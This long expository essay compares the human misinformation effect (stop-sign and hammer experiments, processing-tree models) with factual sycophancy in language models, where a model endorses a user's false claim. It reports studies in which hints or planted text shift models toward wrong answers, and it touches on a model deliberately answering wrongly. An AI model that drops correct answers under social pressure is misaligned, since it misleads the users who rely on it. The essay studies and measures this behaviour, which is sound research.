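# Separating belief change from report bias when context misleads language models

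## The misinformation effect and the same question about language models

In the psychology of memory, the misinformation effect is the finding that people who take in misleading information after an event report the event less accurately than people who did not. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 participants, puts the average effect at 0.735 standard deviations, with wide variation between studies. Hardly anyone doubts that the effect happens, but researchers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether the misleading information damages people's memory of the event or changes only what they say about it.

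Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise the same problem. A model may name Canberra as the capital of Australia in reply to a neutral prompt, which is the question with no misleading text around it, but name Sydney after a user insists on it. This is factual sycophancy, in which a model endorses a user's false claim even though it answers correctly without that claim. A persuasive conversation or a planted document can have the same result. Either the model can no longer retrieve the right answer because of the false claim, or it still can but gives a different one.

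### The stop sign and the yield sign

*Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) is the best-known demonstration of the misinformation effect in humans. In the experiment, 195 students saw 30 colour slides, each for about three seconds, of a red Datsun turning right at an intersection and knocking down a pedestrian on the crosswalk. About half the students saw a stop sign at the intersection and the rest saw a yield sign. Immediately afterwards, they all answered 20 questions. Question 17 asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it stood at the stop sign or, in the other version, the yield sign. It named the correct sign for 95 students and the wrong one for 100. After 20 minutes with an unrelated story, the students looked at pairs of slides and picked the one they thought they had seen, a test on which guessing would give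 50% correct. Of those who had read about the correct sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those who had read about the wrong one.

In this design, the sign on the slide is the original item and the sign in the misleading question is the suggested item. A novel item would be a sign that appeared in neither the slides nor the questions. Studies usually compare a misled condition with a control condition, in which people take the same test without having seen the suggestion. The students who scored 75% had just read a reminder of the right answer, so they were not a control group, and the 34-point gap combines the help from a true detail with the harm from a false one. The last experiment in the same paper gives a cleaner estimate of the harm. Eighty people saw a different accident, which included details such as skis leaning against a tree, and then read a description that either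 mentioned a shovel there or mentioned no such object. Accuracy was 70.8% without the suggestion and 55.3% with it.

Misleading questions also lowered accuracy more when they came later. In an experiment with 648 students, Loftus and colleagues asked the misleading question right after the slides or just before the final test. Accuracy was 46% with the early question and 31.5% with the late one. The researchers took this to mean that a weak memory is easier to alter. But students who had read nothing about a sign were guessing within two days, so at the longer delays most people had little memory of the sign to alter. The low scores at those delays are better evidence that people adopt suggestions than that their memories were changed.

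Loftus had argued since 1975 that the new detail enters the existing memory and changes it, so that the yield sign replaces the stop sign. The 1978 experiments tried to rule out two other explanations. The first was that students remembered the stop sign but went along with the questionnaire. To check this, the experimenters told 90 students after the test what the study was about, then asked which sign they had seen and which sign, if any, the questionnaire had mentioned. Only two of the 17 misled students who had chosen wrongly (12%) gave the pair of answers that would show they had known all along. The second explanation was that students never noticed the sign. To check this, the experimenters had another 90 people fill in a sketch of the scene from memory. Of these, 45% included the correct sign, and the rate was higher when the sketch drew attention to the intersection.

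Neither check is strong evidence. Seventeen is a small group, and students who had just picked the yield slide had some reason to stand by their choice. Half the people failed the drawing test, so many students may have had no memory of the sign at all. Loftus and colleagues conceded that their data could not settle the deeper question of whether the suggestion had replaced the old detail or was competing with it.

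### Four explanations

Abeles and Morton (1999), in *Avoiding Misinformation*, compare the rival accounts. They describe Loftus's as destructive updating, or overwriting, in which the later detail replaces the earlier one in a single record of the accident. Some of the most suggestive evidence for this view comes from memory for colour. In a 1977 experiment by Loftus, people saw a green car and then read that it was blue, and some of them picked a bluish green on a colour wheel. Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, argued that such blends reflected a change in the memory itself, though they granted that a person who remembers both colours could also choose a compromise at the test.

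Coexistence, the view that Abeles and Morton themselves hold, says that people store both details in separate records. The newer record is easier to reach and blocks access to the older one, at least for a time. The best evidence for this view is that people can recover the original memory. When Bekerian and Bowers repeated the stop-sign experiment in 1983, they got the usual effect, but it disappeared once they arranged the test slides in the order of the original story. Because the test comes after the suggestion, a memory that the right test brings back cannot have been erased. Christiaansen and Ochalek (1983), in *Editing misleading information from memory*, reached the same conclusion by warning people that the text contained errors. These people could recover the original facts, even when the warning came some 45 minutes after the text. Failure to recover a memory doesn't show that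 it was erased, however, because researchers may not have found the right cue.

Overwriting and blocked access are both forms of impairment, since on either account the misleading information makes the original item harder or impossible to retrieve. In 1985, McCloskey and Zaragoza denied that there was any impairment. On their account, some people never took in the stop sign, and the suggestion fills the gap. Others remember both signs but choose the suggested one because they assume the experimenter must be right. The suggestion shifts answers toward the suggested item without affecting access to the original, which is pure report bias. They supported this account with the modified test, in which people choose between the original item and a novel one, and the suggested item is not an option. Abeles and Morton accept that both biases exist but reject the claim that misleading information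 does not affect retrieval.

The remaining explanation is source confusion, which Lindsay and Johnson developed in the late 1980s. A person correctly remembers that "yield sign" came up, but wrongly attributes it to the slides instead of the questionnaire. This could happen alongside the processes the other explanations describe. As Abeles and Morton point out, people judge where a memory came from after retrieving it, so the error could occur whatever has happened to the stored memory of the stop sign.

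The question is still open. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), including Loftus, repeated the 1978 timing experiment online with a car accident filmed in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*, and found the effect again. The effect was smaller but still present when participants spread betting points over four options instead of choosing between two, so the wish to please the experimenter explains at most part of it. The effect vanished when the misleading statement came before the accident, although the order should not matter much if people simply report whichever detail is more active in memory. The team cautiously favors overwriting or blocking as the explanation. In 1999, Abeles and Morton had found an effect with the reversed order when they tested with a written checklist of objects, but none when they tested with photographs of the objects. The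 form of the test is one likely reason the reversed design has given different results across studies.

### Access and belief

Much of the dispute came from conflating two questions, whether the person can still retrieve the original item from memory and whether they sincerely believe the suggested one. In *Misinformation and Memory*, Loftus and Hoffman (1989) give the example of Mike, who sees a robber take a hammer from a hardware store. Another customer, Maria, tells him that she saw a screwdriver, and when the police ask him what it was, Mike says "screwdriver". Loftus and Hoffman list several ways he could have come to give that answer. The table sorts these and some related cases by the two questions.

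| | Mike believes it was a screwdriver | Mike does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| He can still recall the hammer | He trusts Maria's memory over his own | He goes along with her to avoid a disagreement |
| Her remark has erased or blocked the hammer | The screwdriver has taken the hammer's place | He has lost the hammer, doubts the screwdriver and guesses |
| He never noticed the tool | He takes up her detail and comes to remember it as his own | He guesses |

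The bottom left cell separates the questions most clearly. Mike's belief is new, false and sincere, but no memory was impaired because he had none to begin with. Loftus and Hoffman thought this happened often in typical experiments and deserved study for its own sake. They also had evidence that misled people mostly mean what they say. In a 1987 experiment, misled participants who chose the suggested item did so with high confidence, and those were the fastest responses. This is evidence against guessing, but it doesn't show whether they ever had a memory of the hammer to lose, since someone who never saw the hammer and someone who forgot it could answer equally quickly and confidently.

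The top left cell, where belief changes without any loss of access, is easy to overlook. Mike can recall the hammer and still reasonably conclude that he must have been mistaken.

For people, the question of access may have no final answer. In 1985, Loftus and colleagues sharply distinguished memory, the stored trace, from report, the observed performance, but remarked that researchers could not get inside their subjects' heads to compare the two. Even when a person sincerely gives a false report, they may still have an intact trace that they cannot access. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) still describes misinformation as contaminating memories and people as updating them, with source errors as part of the explanation.

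### What a language model stores, reads and computes

Researchers can read every number a language model uses, and it helps to know which numbers do what.

The weights are the model's trained parameters, often many billions of them. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well, and they hold whatever the model has learned about capitals or chemistry. They stay fixed in ordinary use. The context is the text the model receives as input, including the operator's instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and the model's own earlier replies. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes activations, which are long lists of numbers, in a series of layers that each work on the results of the previous layer. It uses the activations at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software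 picks one, adds it to the context, and runs the model again to produce the next.

Only the model's output corresponds to what psychologists call the report. The counterpart of the memory depends on where the true fact is. In the Sydney example, the true fact is in the weights and the false one is in the context. In the other case, both are in the context, as when a police report near the top says that the car stopped at a stop sign and a later message mentions the yield sign. The second case is closer to the slide experiment, while the first is more like misleading people about something they have known for years. Results from one case may not carry over to the other. The 1978 paper noted a hint of this in humans. Dooling and Christiaansen had misled people about famous persons and found that early misinformation did more harm than late, the reverse of the stop-sign result.

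### What overwriting could mean in a model

Telling the model that the capital is Sydney doesn't change its weights, so the claim can't erase the fact stored there unless someone later trains the model on the conversation. A new conversation starts from the same model, which will say Canberra again. But the claim could still block access to the fact. A fact in the weights has no effect until the model computes activations that express it, and if the question comes after the false claim, the claim is part of the input to that computation. The claim could prevent the model from recalling "Canberra" at all, or it could leave the recall intact and change only the final choice of answer.

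When both facts are in the context, the argument depends on how the model processes text. Nearly all current language models are transformers or contain large parts of one. In a transformer, tokens draw information from one another through an operation called attention. The standard kind for generating text is causal, meaning that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In every layer, the activations for token 50 are computed from the previous layer's activations for tokens 1 to 50, so they depend only on the text up to that token. A yield sign mentioned at token 900 therefore doesn't change the activations already computed for the stop sign. Software uses this property to save computation by storing intermediate results for the earlier text and reusing them.

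So a later suggestion cannot overwrite the model's record of an earlier sentence. It can still keep that record from having any influence. An attention step gives every available token a score *s* and turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

share of token *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

Suppose only one token matters when the model answers, the word "stop" with a score of 2. It gets 100% of the attention. If the word "yield" then appears later in the text with a score of 4, the share for "stop" falls to about 12%, though its own record hasn't changed. A real model has many such steps in every layer, and they can give different results, but the arithmetic shows how an intact record can receive little attention. This is very close to what the coexistence camp proposed for people.

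The record of the stop sign is certainly there, so the open question is what the model retrieves from it and what it represents as true when it answers. Researchers try to read what the model represents as true with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property such as truth from activations. "Believes" has a thin meaning here, roughly that the model's internal state represents the claim as true and that its other answers are consistent with the claim. In that sense, the two questions about Mike also apply to a model, and their answers can differ in the same ways.

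This protection applies only when the true statement comes first. If the false statement comes first, the model computes its activations for the true one with the false one already in its context, so the false statement may influence them. Abeles and Morton allowed that something similar could happen in people who read a wrong description before seeing the picture, because the record of the description helps them interpret the picture and a false detail could enter the new record.

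Some systems can overwrite in the plain sense of the word. Recurrent models keep no archive of activations for earlier tokens. They carry forward a state of fixed size, and each new token modifies it. In one family, DeltaNet, the state works like a lookup table, and when a new value arrives under a key that already has one, the next lookup returns

(1 − β) × old value + β × new value

where β is a number, here between 0 and 1, that the model computes from the incoming token. (The formula assumes keys of length one.) At β = 1 the old value is gone from the table. In between, the lookup returns a mixture, much like the bluish-green car. Some recent models combine recurrent layers with attention layers, and in those only the attention layers keep the archive.

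The other exception can occur with any type of network, including an ordinary transformer. Agents, which are models that use tools to work through long tasks, often outgrow their context. Many then write a summary and continue from that alone, or keep a file of notes that they revise as they go. If the summary says "yield sign" and the police report has dropped out of the context, nothing the model reads from then on will mention the stop sign. Anyone who tests such an agent should check its notes first, because if the original item is no longer in them, a wrong answer is not evidence about retrieval.

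## Taking the suggested answer off the test

On the usual test, people who have forgotten the hammer and people who merely prefer the suggested screwdriver can give the same wrong answer. McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) argued in *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events* that this flaw undermined the existing evidence for memory impairment. Their modified test, which leaves the screwdriver out of the answer choices, also works for language models with a few adjustments.

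### How accuracy can fall when nobody forgets

They suppose that 40% of people remember the hammer at the test, whether or not anyone has misled them. In the control condition, the other 60% guess between hammer and screwdriver. Half of them guess right, so the group scores 40 + 30 = 70%.

Suppose half of the 60% of misled people who don't remember the hammer remember reading about a screwdriver. They have no reason to doubt the text, so they choose the screwdriver, and only the remaining 30% guess. The score drops to 40 + 15 = 55%. Some people who remember the hammer will also remember the screwdriver, and may trust the experimenter's account over their own memory. If 10% of the group choose the screwdriver for this reason, the score falls to 45%. The misinformation effect is then 25 points, even though we assumed that as many people remember the hammer as in the control condition.

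In the modified test, people choose between the hammer and a wrench. The table shows, for 100 people taking each test, how many in each group answer correctly.

| Out of 100 people | Control | Misled, hammer or screwdriver | Misled, hammer or wrench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 remember the hammer and rely on that memory | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 remember the hammer but trust the text more | 10 | 0 | 10 |
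| 30 have no memory of the hammer but remember the text | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 30 remember neither | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total correct | 70 | 45 | 70 |

The text doesn't help the ten people who would have deferred to it choose between a hammer and a wrench, so they fall back on what they saw. The thirty who would have adopted the screwdriver have to guess, as they would have in the control condition. Neither kind of report bias affects the score now, so the misled group scores 70% again. Impairment would still lower the score. If the text had erased or blocked the memory of the hammer in 20 of the 40 people who had it, those 20 would be guessing too, and the score would be 60%.

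### Six experiments

McCloskey and Zaragoza ran six experiments with this test. People watched slides in which a maintenance man repairs a chair in an office and steals some money and a calculator. They then read an account of the incident that gave false details about some objects, such as the tool, and described the others only vaguely. Each person was therefore tested on both misled and control items. Some people took the original test and others the modified one. Across the experiments, accuracy on the original test was 37% for misled items and 72% for control items. On the modified test, it was 72% and 75%.

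The 37% score alone shows that many people chose the screwdriver because of the text. People who had forgotten the hammer and remembered no other tool in its place would have guessed, and as a group they would have scored 50%.

The modified test also gives a rough limit on how much of the 35-point gap could come from lost memories. People who lose the memory go from answering correctly to guessing, with a 50% chance of being right, so a 3-point drop corresponds to about 6% of people losing it. Even if all of them chose the screwdriver on the original test, they would account for only 6 of the 35 points. The rest would have to come from people who never had the hammer in memory or who remembered it but chose the screwdriver anyway. This estimate has sampling error, and a small memory loss would fit the data about as well as none, so McCloskey and Zaragoza's conclusion that misleading information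 does not impair memory was stronger than their data supported.

### Second guesses and a red yield sign

Some earlier results seemed to contradict them. In work Loftus published in 1979, people chose among the original item, the suggested item and a novel one, and those who chose wrongly got a second try. Their second guesses were no better than chance. Loftus took this as evidence that the original memory was gone, since anyone who still had it should have chosen the original item once the suggested one was ruled out.

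McCloskey and Zaragoza answered that the procedure selects people who had no memory to begin with. Most people who remember the hammer choose it the first time and never reach the second guess. Suppose that nobody in the example above defers to the text. The 30 people who know the screwdriver only from the text choose it, as do 10 of the 30 who remember neither tool and pick at random from the three options. None of these 40 ever had the hammer in memory, so half of them will pick it on the second try, which is chance performance even though no memory was damaged.

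But the second guesses are evidence against one part of their account. If ten more people had chosen the screwdriver because they trusted the experimenter, while still remembering the hammer, all ten would have got the second guess right, making 30 of 50 correct, or 60%. The actual results were at chance, which suggests that few people deferred in this way and that most of the report bias came from people filling a gap in memory.

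Weinberg, Wadsworth and Baron (1983) posed a harder problem because they used a test much like the modified one and still found an effect. As Loftus and colleagues describe the study, people saw a car at a yellow yield sign, and some then read about a stop sign. Everyone then chose between a yellow yield sign and a red one. The misled people did worse than the control group, even though the stop sign was not an option.

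McCloskey and Zaragoza blamed the choice of items. Stop signs are red, so a person who had adopted the stop sign from the text would lean toward the red yield sign as the nearest match. The supposedly novel item therefore contained part of the suggestion. The experimenters also had not counterbalanced the signs, so nobody saw the red sign in the slides and had the yellow one as the wrong answer. Loftus and colleagues thought the choice of items was fortunate. They saw the red yield sign as a compromise between the two sources, with its shape from the slides and its colour from the text. They took picking it as evidence of a blended memory, which a choice between hammer and wrench would have hidden.

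The result fits both readings, so it doesn't favor either. McCloskey and Zaragoza's point matters more for designing such a test. The novel item has to be as unlike the suggested item as the original is, or the difference in resemblance will bring back the bias the test was meant to remove.

### Guessing hides small losses

In their 1985 reply, Loftus and colleagues mainly objected that the modified test is too insensitive. It has only two options, so if misleading information makes 10% of people forget the hammer, half of them will still guess it. Accuracy then falls by only 5 points, which a modest experiment can easily miss.

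Loftus and colleagues recommended a betting form, on which people spread 100 points over four options. Someone fairly sure of the hammer might give it 70 points and each other option 10, while someone with no idea would give each option 25. In an undergraduate thesis from the same year, William Benzing repeated McCloskey and Zaragoza's procedure with this form and found that misled people did worse on both the original and the modified test. The effect was much smaller on the modified test, and Loftus and colleagues conceded that a substantial part of the usual effect probably came from people who had never taken in the original and were biased toward the suggestion. By this point the two sides disagreed mainly about whether the rest of the effect was small or zero.

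In their answer to the reply, McCloskey and Zaragoza defended the test's sensitivity, and for large effects the arithmetic supports them. If lost memories had caused the whole 35-point gap on the original test, about 35% of people would have forgotten the hammer. About half of them would have guessed correctly on the modified test, so scores would have dropped by 17 or 18 points, but McCloskey and Zaragoza found a drop of only 3. Guessing could still hide a small effect, however, and some later experiments with the same test did find impairment.

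In *Misleading Postevent Information and Recall of the Original Event*, Zaragoza, McCloskey and Jamis (1987) avoided the guessing problem by having people recall the item instead of choosing it from a list. They worded each question so that the suggested item could not be a proper answer. For example, if the slides show a can of cola and the text mentions a can of peanuts, the question "Which soft drink was it?" rules out the peanuts. Few people will guess the right brand, so a lost memory lowers the score by nearly a full point instead of half a point. Recall also avoids another possible problem with the modified test, where printing the word "hammer" on the answer sheet may itself bring back a blocked memory. Misled people recalled the original items about as well as the control group did.

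### The same test with a model's scores

Language models avoid part of the guessing problem, because a researcher can often read how strongly the model favors each option as well as which one it picks. Before producing a token, a model computes a score for every candidate, called a logit. The exponential formula that turns attention scores into shares also turns logits into probabilities. When only two options are in play, the chance of choosing the original depends on the difference between their scores:

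P(original) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of original − score of other)))

This readout gives each option a finely graded score. Suppose the original answer scores 2 under the neutral prompt and every other option scores 0, so the original wins 88% of two-way choices. Report bias adds *b* to the suggested option's score and leaves the other scores unchanged, while impairment lowers the original's score. The results below use *b* = 3 and a drop of 1 for impairment.

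| | Original wins against the suggested item | Original wins against a novel item |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 88% | 88% |
| Report bias only | 27% | 88% |
| Impairment only | 73% | 73% |
| Both | 12% | 73% |

The first column mixes the two influences, and the second responds only to impairment.

Scores are the right comparison here because the original's share of the total probability can fall even when its score stays the same. In this example, if the list has the original, the suggested item and two novel ones, the original starts at 71%. Report bias of 3 cuts that to 25%, although the original's score is still 2, because the four probabilities have to add up to one. *Check My Work?* (2025), which measures sycophancy in a simulated educational setting, found that when the user mentioned wrong options, probability shifted toward them, and options the user left out generally became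 less likely. Pure report bias would produce this pattern, and so would a mixture of bias and impairment.

Measures that compare only the original and suggested items have a similar gap. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave 13 open models multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and read the scores of the option letters at the point where the answer begins. This readout is sound, since the letter the models went on to write matched the top score in at least 98.5% of cases for all but two models. The main measure, called push, is how far the original answer's lead over the suggested option falls when the sentence is present. In the example above, a push of 3 could mean that the suggested item rose from 0 to 3, or that the original fell from 2 to −1. In the first case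 the original still beats a novel item 88% of the time, and in the second only 27%. The readout covers every letter, so it includes the scores needed to distinguish these cases, but push doesn't use them.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, come closest to the missing comparison. They tested three small models from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families, each on 800 questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. To each question they added a hint in the form "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?", or the same with a friend or a dog in place of the professor. The models reasoned in writing before they answered, so the team didn't use raw logits. They ran each question 200 or 500 times per condition and computed log-odds from the counts. (The log-odds of an option is the logarithm of the probability of choosing it divided by the probability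 of not choosing it. When the other options keep their proportions, it moves by the same amount as the option's score.)

In Qwen, the hint raised the named option by an average of 2.4 when it came from the dog and 3.9 when it came from the professor. In Gemma, the figures were 2.1 and 3.4, so the value of 3 in the worked example is realistic. The odds among the other three options stayed nearly the same. A formula that changes only the named option accounted for 95% to 99% of the total shift in the answers, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions.

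The small remainder offers a clue about impairment. If hints made known answers harder to reach, the strongest remaining option should lose ground to the weaker ones. In Qwen the opposite happened: odds of 3 to 1 between two options the hint didn't name grew to about 3.5 to 1. The clearest loss was in SmolLM with the professor's hint, where odds of 3 to 1 shrank to about 2.6 to 1. In the worked example, a loss of that size would lower the original from 88% to 85% against a novel item.

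This is decent evidence that a one-line hint works mostly by report bias, or by something that looks just like it, in models of this size. It is not a clean test of impairment, though, because Guo and colleagues chose which option the hint named without regard to which answer was right, and their averages include questions that the models could not answer even without the hint. Those averages could hide a loss confined to answers the models knew well.

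The result also says little about sincerity, because a change of belief would leave the same pattern. Guo and colleagues work out what an ideal reasoner would do with a predictor that names the right answer with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of three wrong ones at random. Such a reasoner raises the named option's log-odds by

log(3*r* / (1 − *r*))

and leaves the relative odds of the others alone. A shift of 3 is what this reasoner would show after hearing from a predictor that is right 87% of the time. So unchanged odds between the original and a novel item are evidence that the model can still reach the original, but they don't reveal whether it has come to accept the suggestion. The same goes for Mike, who could recall the hammer and still believe Maria.

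Sensible updating is unlikely to explain most of the shift. In another experiment, the team told Qwen and Gemma that the predictor was right 25% of the time, which is chance on four options, so its answer should have had no effect. The option it named still rose by 2.7 in Qwen and 1.6 in Gemma. This rules out a well-calibrated change of belief, but the models may still have believed the predictor more than they should have.

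### A modified test for models

No published study appears to have given a language model the modified test itself, with the suggested answer missing from the list. The design that follows is therefore a proposal. It starts with questions that the model answers correctly in the neutral prompt, since a model that never knew the answer has nothing to lose. For the capital of Australia, the original item is Canberra and the suggested item is Sydney. The researcher puts the question with and without the misleading context, each time with a list that includes Canberra and leaves out Sydney. The result is the change in Canberra's lead:

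change = (Canberra − novel item, misled) − (Canberra − novel item, neutral)

where each name stands for that option's score. Zero means no sign of impairment, and a negative number means that Canberra lost ground.

Removing the suggested answer from the list is different from leaving it in and ignoring its score. If Sydney stays on the list, it is part of the model's input and can affect the odds between Canberra and Darwin. Removing it changes the input, so the model computes those odds again without it. The two methods may well give the same odds, but this has to be tested.

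The context should name the suggested answer in words. Guo et al. and Yao et al. both named it by letter, which works as long as the option stays on the list. If the user has insisted on "B" and the shortened list reassigns B to Darwin, the bias toward B will favor Darwin, and the result will look like impairment.

Choosing the novel item takes more care. Melbourne would be a poor choice because it resembles Sydney as a large, famous coastal city and was once the seat of the Australian government. If a text about Sydney adds 3 to Sydney's score and 1 to Melbourne's, Canberra's share against Melbourne falls from 88% to 73%, the same figure the table gives for real impairment. This is the same problem as with the red yield sign. Using several novel items helps to catch it, because impairment lowers Canberra's share against all of them, while resemblance raises the scores of only some. Rotating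 the roles across runs also helps, so that Darwin is sometimes the suggestion and Sydney sometimes the novel item.

In the human experiments, control participants also read an account of the incident, but it left the critical detail vague. A neutral prompt has no such text, so a long planted document could lower Canberra's lead just by being long and distracting. A second control, with a document of the same length that makes no claim about the capital, would measure this effect. Yao and colleagues included a smaller control of this kind, a sentence saying only that a given letter is one of the listed options. It separates the effect of endorsing an option from the effect of mentioning it.

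Percentages can mislead when the model is very sure. If Canberra leads by 10, a drop of 1 changes its share by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Researchers should therefore report the change in scores and group questions by the size of the initial lead, as Yao and colleagues do. For models that reason in writing before they answer, the scores at the final answer mostly reflect what the model has just written. It is better to run these models many times and calculate log-odds from the counts, as Guo and colleagues did.

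A version without a list could follow the 1987 recall experiments. The question "Which inland city is the capital of Australia?" rules out Sydney, which is on the coast, without putting the word "Canberra" into the context. But "inland" also hints that the earlier claim was wrong, so a correct answer might mean that the model noticed the contradiction. The result is easier to interpret when the cue excludes the suggested item without bearing on whether the claim was true.

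### When the original loses ground for other reasons

The claim that Sydney is the capital counts equally against Canberra and Darwin, so it should not change the odds between them on the modified test. But many misleading texts also contain claims against Canberra in particular. A user may write that Canberra is a common mistake, or a planted document may include a long explanation of why it can't be the capital. These claims lower Canberra's score, even if the model can retrieve the correct answer as easily as before.

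Guo and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. When the professor hinted that a given option was *not* the answer, that option fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. In the worked example, drops of that size would take the original from 88% against a novel item to 25% (Qwen) and 62% (Gemma). These figures could be read as severe impairment, even though the models may only have been following the professor.

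A partial remedy is to have the text also reject one of the novel items in the same words, so that the penalty applies to both sides of the comparison. The two penalties would not cancel exactly, because in the same experiment, options the model had favored at 80% fell further than those it had favored at 20%, by about 0.6 in Qwen and 0.4 in Gemma. A remaining drop of about half a point would therefore not be evidence of impairment.

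Instructions to answer wrongly cause the same problem. A model that follows the instruction "Give an incorrect answer to every question" will avoid Canberra, so its score on the modified test will fall sharply. The size of the drop can show whether the model still has access to the right answer. A model that had lost access would still pick Canberra about half the time. If it picks Canberra only 5% of the time, it must be using the right answer to avoid it. Clinicians apply the same logic to patients who may be faking memory loss, since a patient who does far worse than chance on two-way choices probably knows the answers. The inference holds only if the context never mentions Canberra, because a model can avoid a name it has been told to reject without knowing anything about Australia.

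## Asking for a second detail that only the original memory holds

A lower score on the modified test shows that people have lost access to a memory, but not whether the misleading text erased the memory or only blocked it. Wagenaar and Boer (1987) designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. It relied on people usually remembering more about an object than the one detail a false text contradicts. Someone who saw a traffic light may also remember that it was green, and a text that mentions a stop sign instead doesn't suggest a different colour for the light.

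### The colour of the light

The experiment had 562 participants and four phases. Everyone first saw a picture story about a car hitting a pedestrian. In one picture the car was at an intersection with a traffic light, which was red, yellow or green. The participants then answered questions about the story, one of which asked whether a pedestrian was crossing when the car approached the "traffic light", the "stop sign" or just the "intersection", depending on the group. In the third phase they chose between pairs of pictures, one of which showed the intersection with a traffic light or with a stop sign. Finally, the experimenters told everyone that the traffic light was correct and asked what colour it had been.

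The most informative answers come from people who read about the stop sign and then chose it. If the text erased their memory of the light, the correction can't restore it, and they have to guess the colour, with a one in three chance of being right. If the text only suppressed the memory, those who had noticed the colour should be able to recall and name it once they learn that the stop sign was wrong.

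Wagenaar and Boer also considered a no-conflict account, close to McCloskey and Zaragoza's, in which the stop sign influences only people who never took in the light or had already forgotten it. These people would also guess the colour, so chance performance after a wrong choice fits both this account and erasure. But erasure would destroy some memories of the colour, so the misled group as a whole should name fewer colours correctly than the group that read "intersection", whereas on the no-conflict account the two groups should do equally well.

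### From an account to a number

To compare the accounts, Wagenaar and Boer wrote each one as a multinomial processing tree, a diagram that divides a person's mental process into steps, each with its own probability. Every path through the tree ends in a pattern of answers, such as the right picture and the wrong colour. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that path, and adding the chances of all paths that end in the same pattern gives the share of people who should show it.

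Vandekerckhove, Matzke and Wagenmakers (2014), in *Model Comparison and the Principle of Parsimony*, describe the no-conflict tree for the misled group. With probability *p*, a person takes in the traffic light and later chooses the right picture. Such a person also takes in the colour with probability *c*, and otherwise guesses it. With probability 1 − *p*, a person has no memory of the light. Such a person takes in the stop sign from the question with probability *q* and chooses the wrong picture, and otherwise picks a picture at random. Everyone with no memory of the light has to guess the colour, and two thirds of them get it wrong.

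Two paths therefore lead to two wrong answers, one for people who took in only the stop sign and one for people who took in nothing and guessed badly both times:

P(two errors) = (1 − *p*) × *q* × 2/3 + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) × 1/2 × 2/3

Under this account, *p* = *q* = 0.50 fitted the data best. The first path then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.167, and the second has half that, about 0.083. They sum to 0.25, so a quarter of the misled group should get both questions wrong.

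The other two accounts add one step for people who took in both the light and the stop sign. In the erasure tree, the stop sign destroys the memory of the light with probability *d*. If this happens, the person chooses the wrong picture and guesses the colour. In the coexistence tree, the stop sign suppresses the memory instead, with probability *s*. The person still chooses the wrong picture, but after the correction does as well on the colour as if the suggestion had never appeared. Setting *d* or *s* to zero reduces the corresponding tree to the no-conflict tree.

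The table shows what the trees predict with *p* = *q* = 0.50 and *c* = 0.57, assuming the stop sign erases or suppresses half the memories it could.

| | Right picture | Right colour, whole group | Right colour, people who chose the stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read "intersection" | 75% | 52% | 33% |
| Misled, no conflict | 63% | 52% | 33% |
| Misled, half erased | 50% | 48% | 33% |
| Misled, half suppressed | 50% | 52% | 43% |

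Erasure and suppression lower the picture score by the same amount, and only the colour question distinguishes them. The differences on that question are small, even though the example assumes a strong effect, because half the people never took in the light and many of the others didn't notice its colour.

### Three accounts that fit almost equally well

Fitting a tree means finding the probabilities that make the observed answers most likely. Wagenaar and Boer obtained these estimates:

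| | *p* (light) | *c* (colour) | *q* (stop sign) | Extra step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 | none |
| Erasure | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 | *d* = 0.00 |
| Coexistence | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.43 | *s* = 0.20 |

The stop sign erased no memories in the best-fitting erasure tree, and suppressed a fifth of the memories it could have in the best-fitting coexistence tree. Wagenaar and Boer found that the no-conflict tree fitted the data almost perfectly, and they accepted it as the simplest of the three. They also admitted that telling the three apart "appeared to be impossible in actual practice".

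Under the coexistence tree, the share of misled people with a suppressed memory is 0.55 × 0.43 × 0.20, or just under 5%. That is about nine people if the misled group was a third of the sample. Roughly 69 people would have chosen the stop sign, and about 26 of them should have named the right colour, compared with 23 if everyone was guessing. Chance alone can easily shift such a count by four, which is more than the expected difference of three.

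Vandekerckhove and colleagues re-analysed the data with four methods that balance a model's fit against its flexibility. A comparison on fit alone would never favor the no-conflict tree, because an extra parameter can never make the best fit worse. Each method's results can be converted into weights that add up to one, with better models getting higher weights.

| | AIC | BIC | Description length | Bayesian |
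|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Erasure | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Coexistence | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter to a measure of misfit. The coexistence tree's better fit almost exactly offsets the penalty for its extra parameter, so its AIC is about the same as the no-conflict tree's. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) uses a penalty that grows with the sample size, here 6.33 per parameter, and it favors the no-conflict tree clearly but not decisively. Minimum description length rates models by how well they compress the data. Its penalty also depends on how many different patterns of data a model could have fitted, and the two trees again score nearly the same.

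The Bayes factor is the ratio of how probable the data are under two models, averaged over all the parameter values each model allows. *Bayesian explorations in mathematical psychology* (Matzke, 2014), a thesis that includes a version of the chapter, reports a Bayes factor of 1.39 for coexistence over no conflict, which is next to no evidence. The factor is 2.77 for no conflict over erasure and 3.86 for coexistence over erasure. Only the last figure reaches the conventional threshold for moderate evidence, and not by much.

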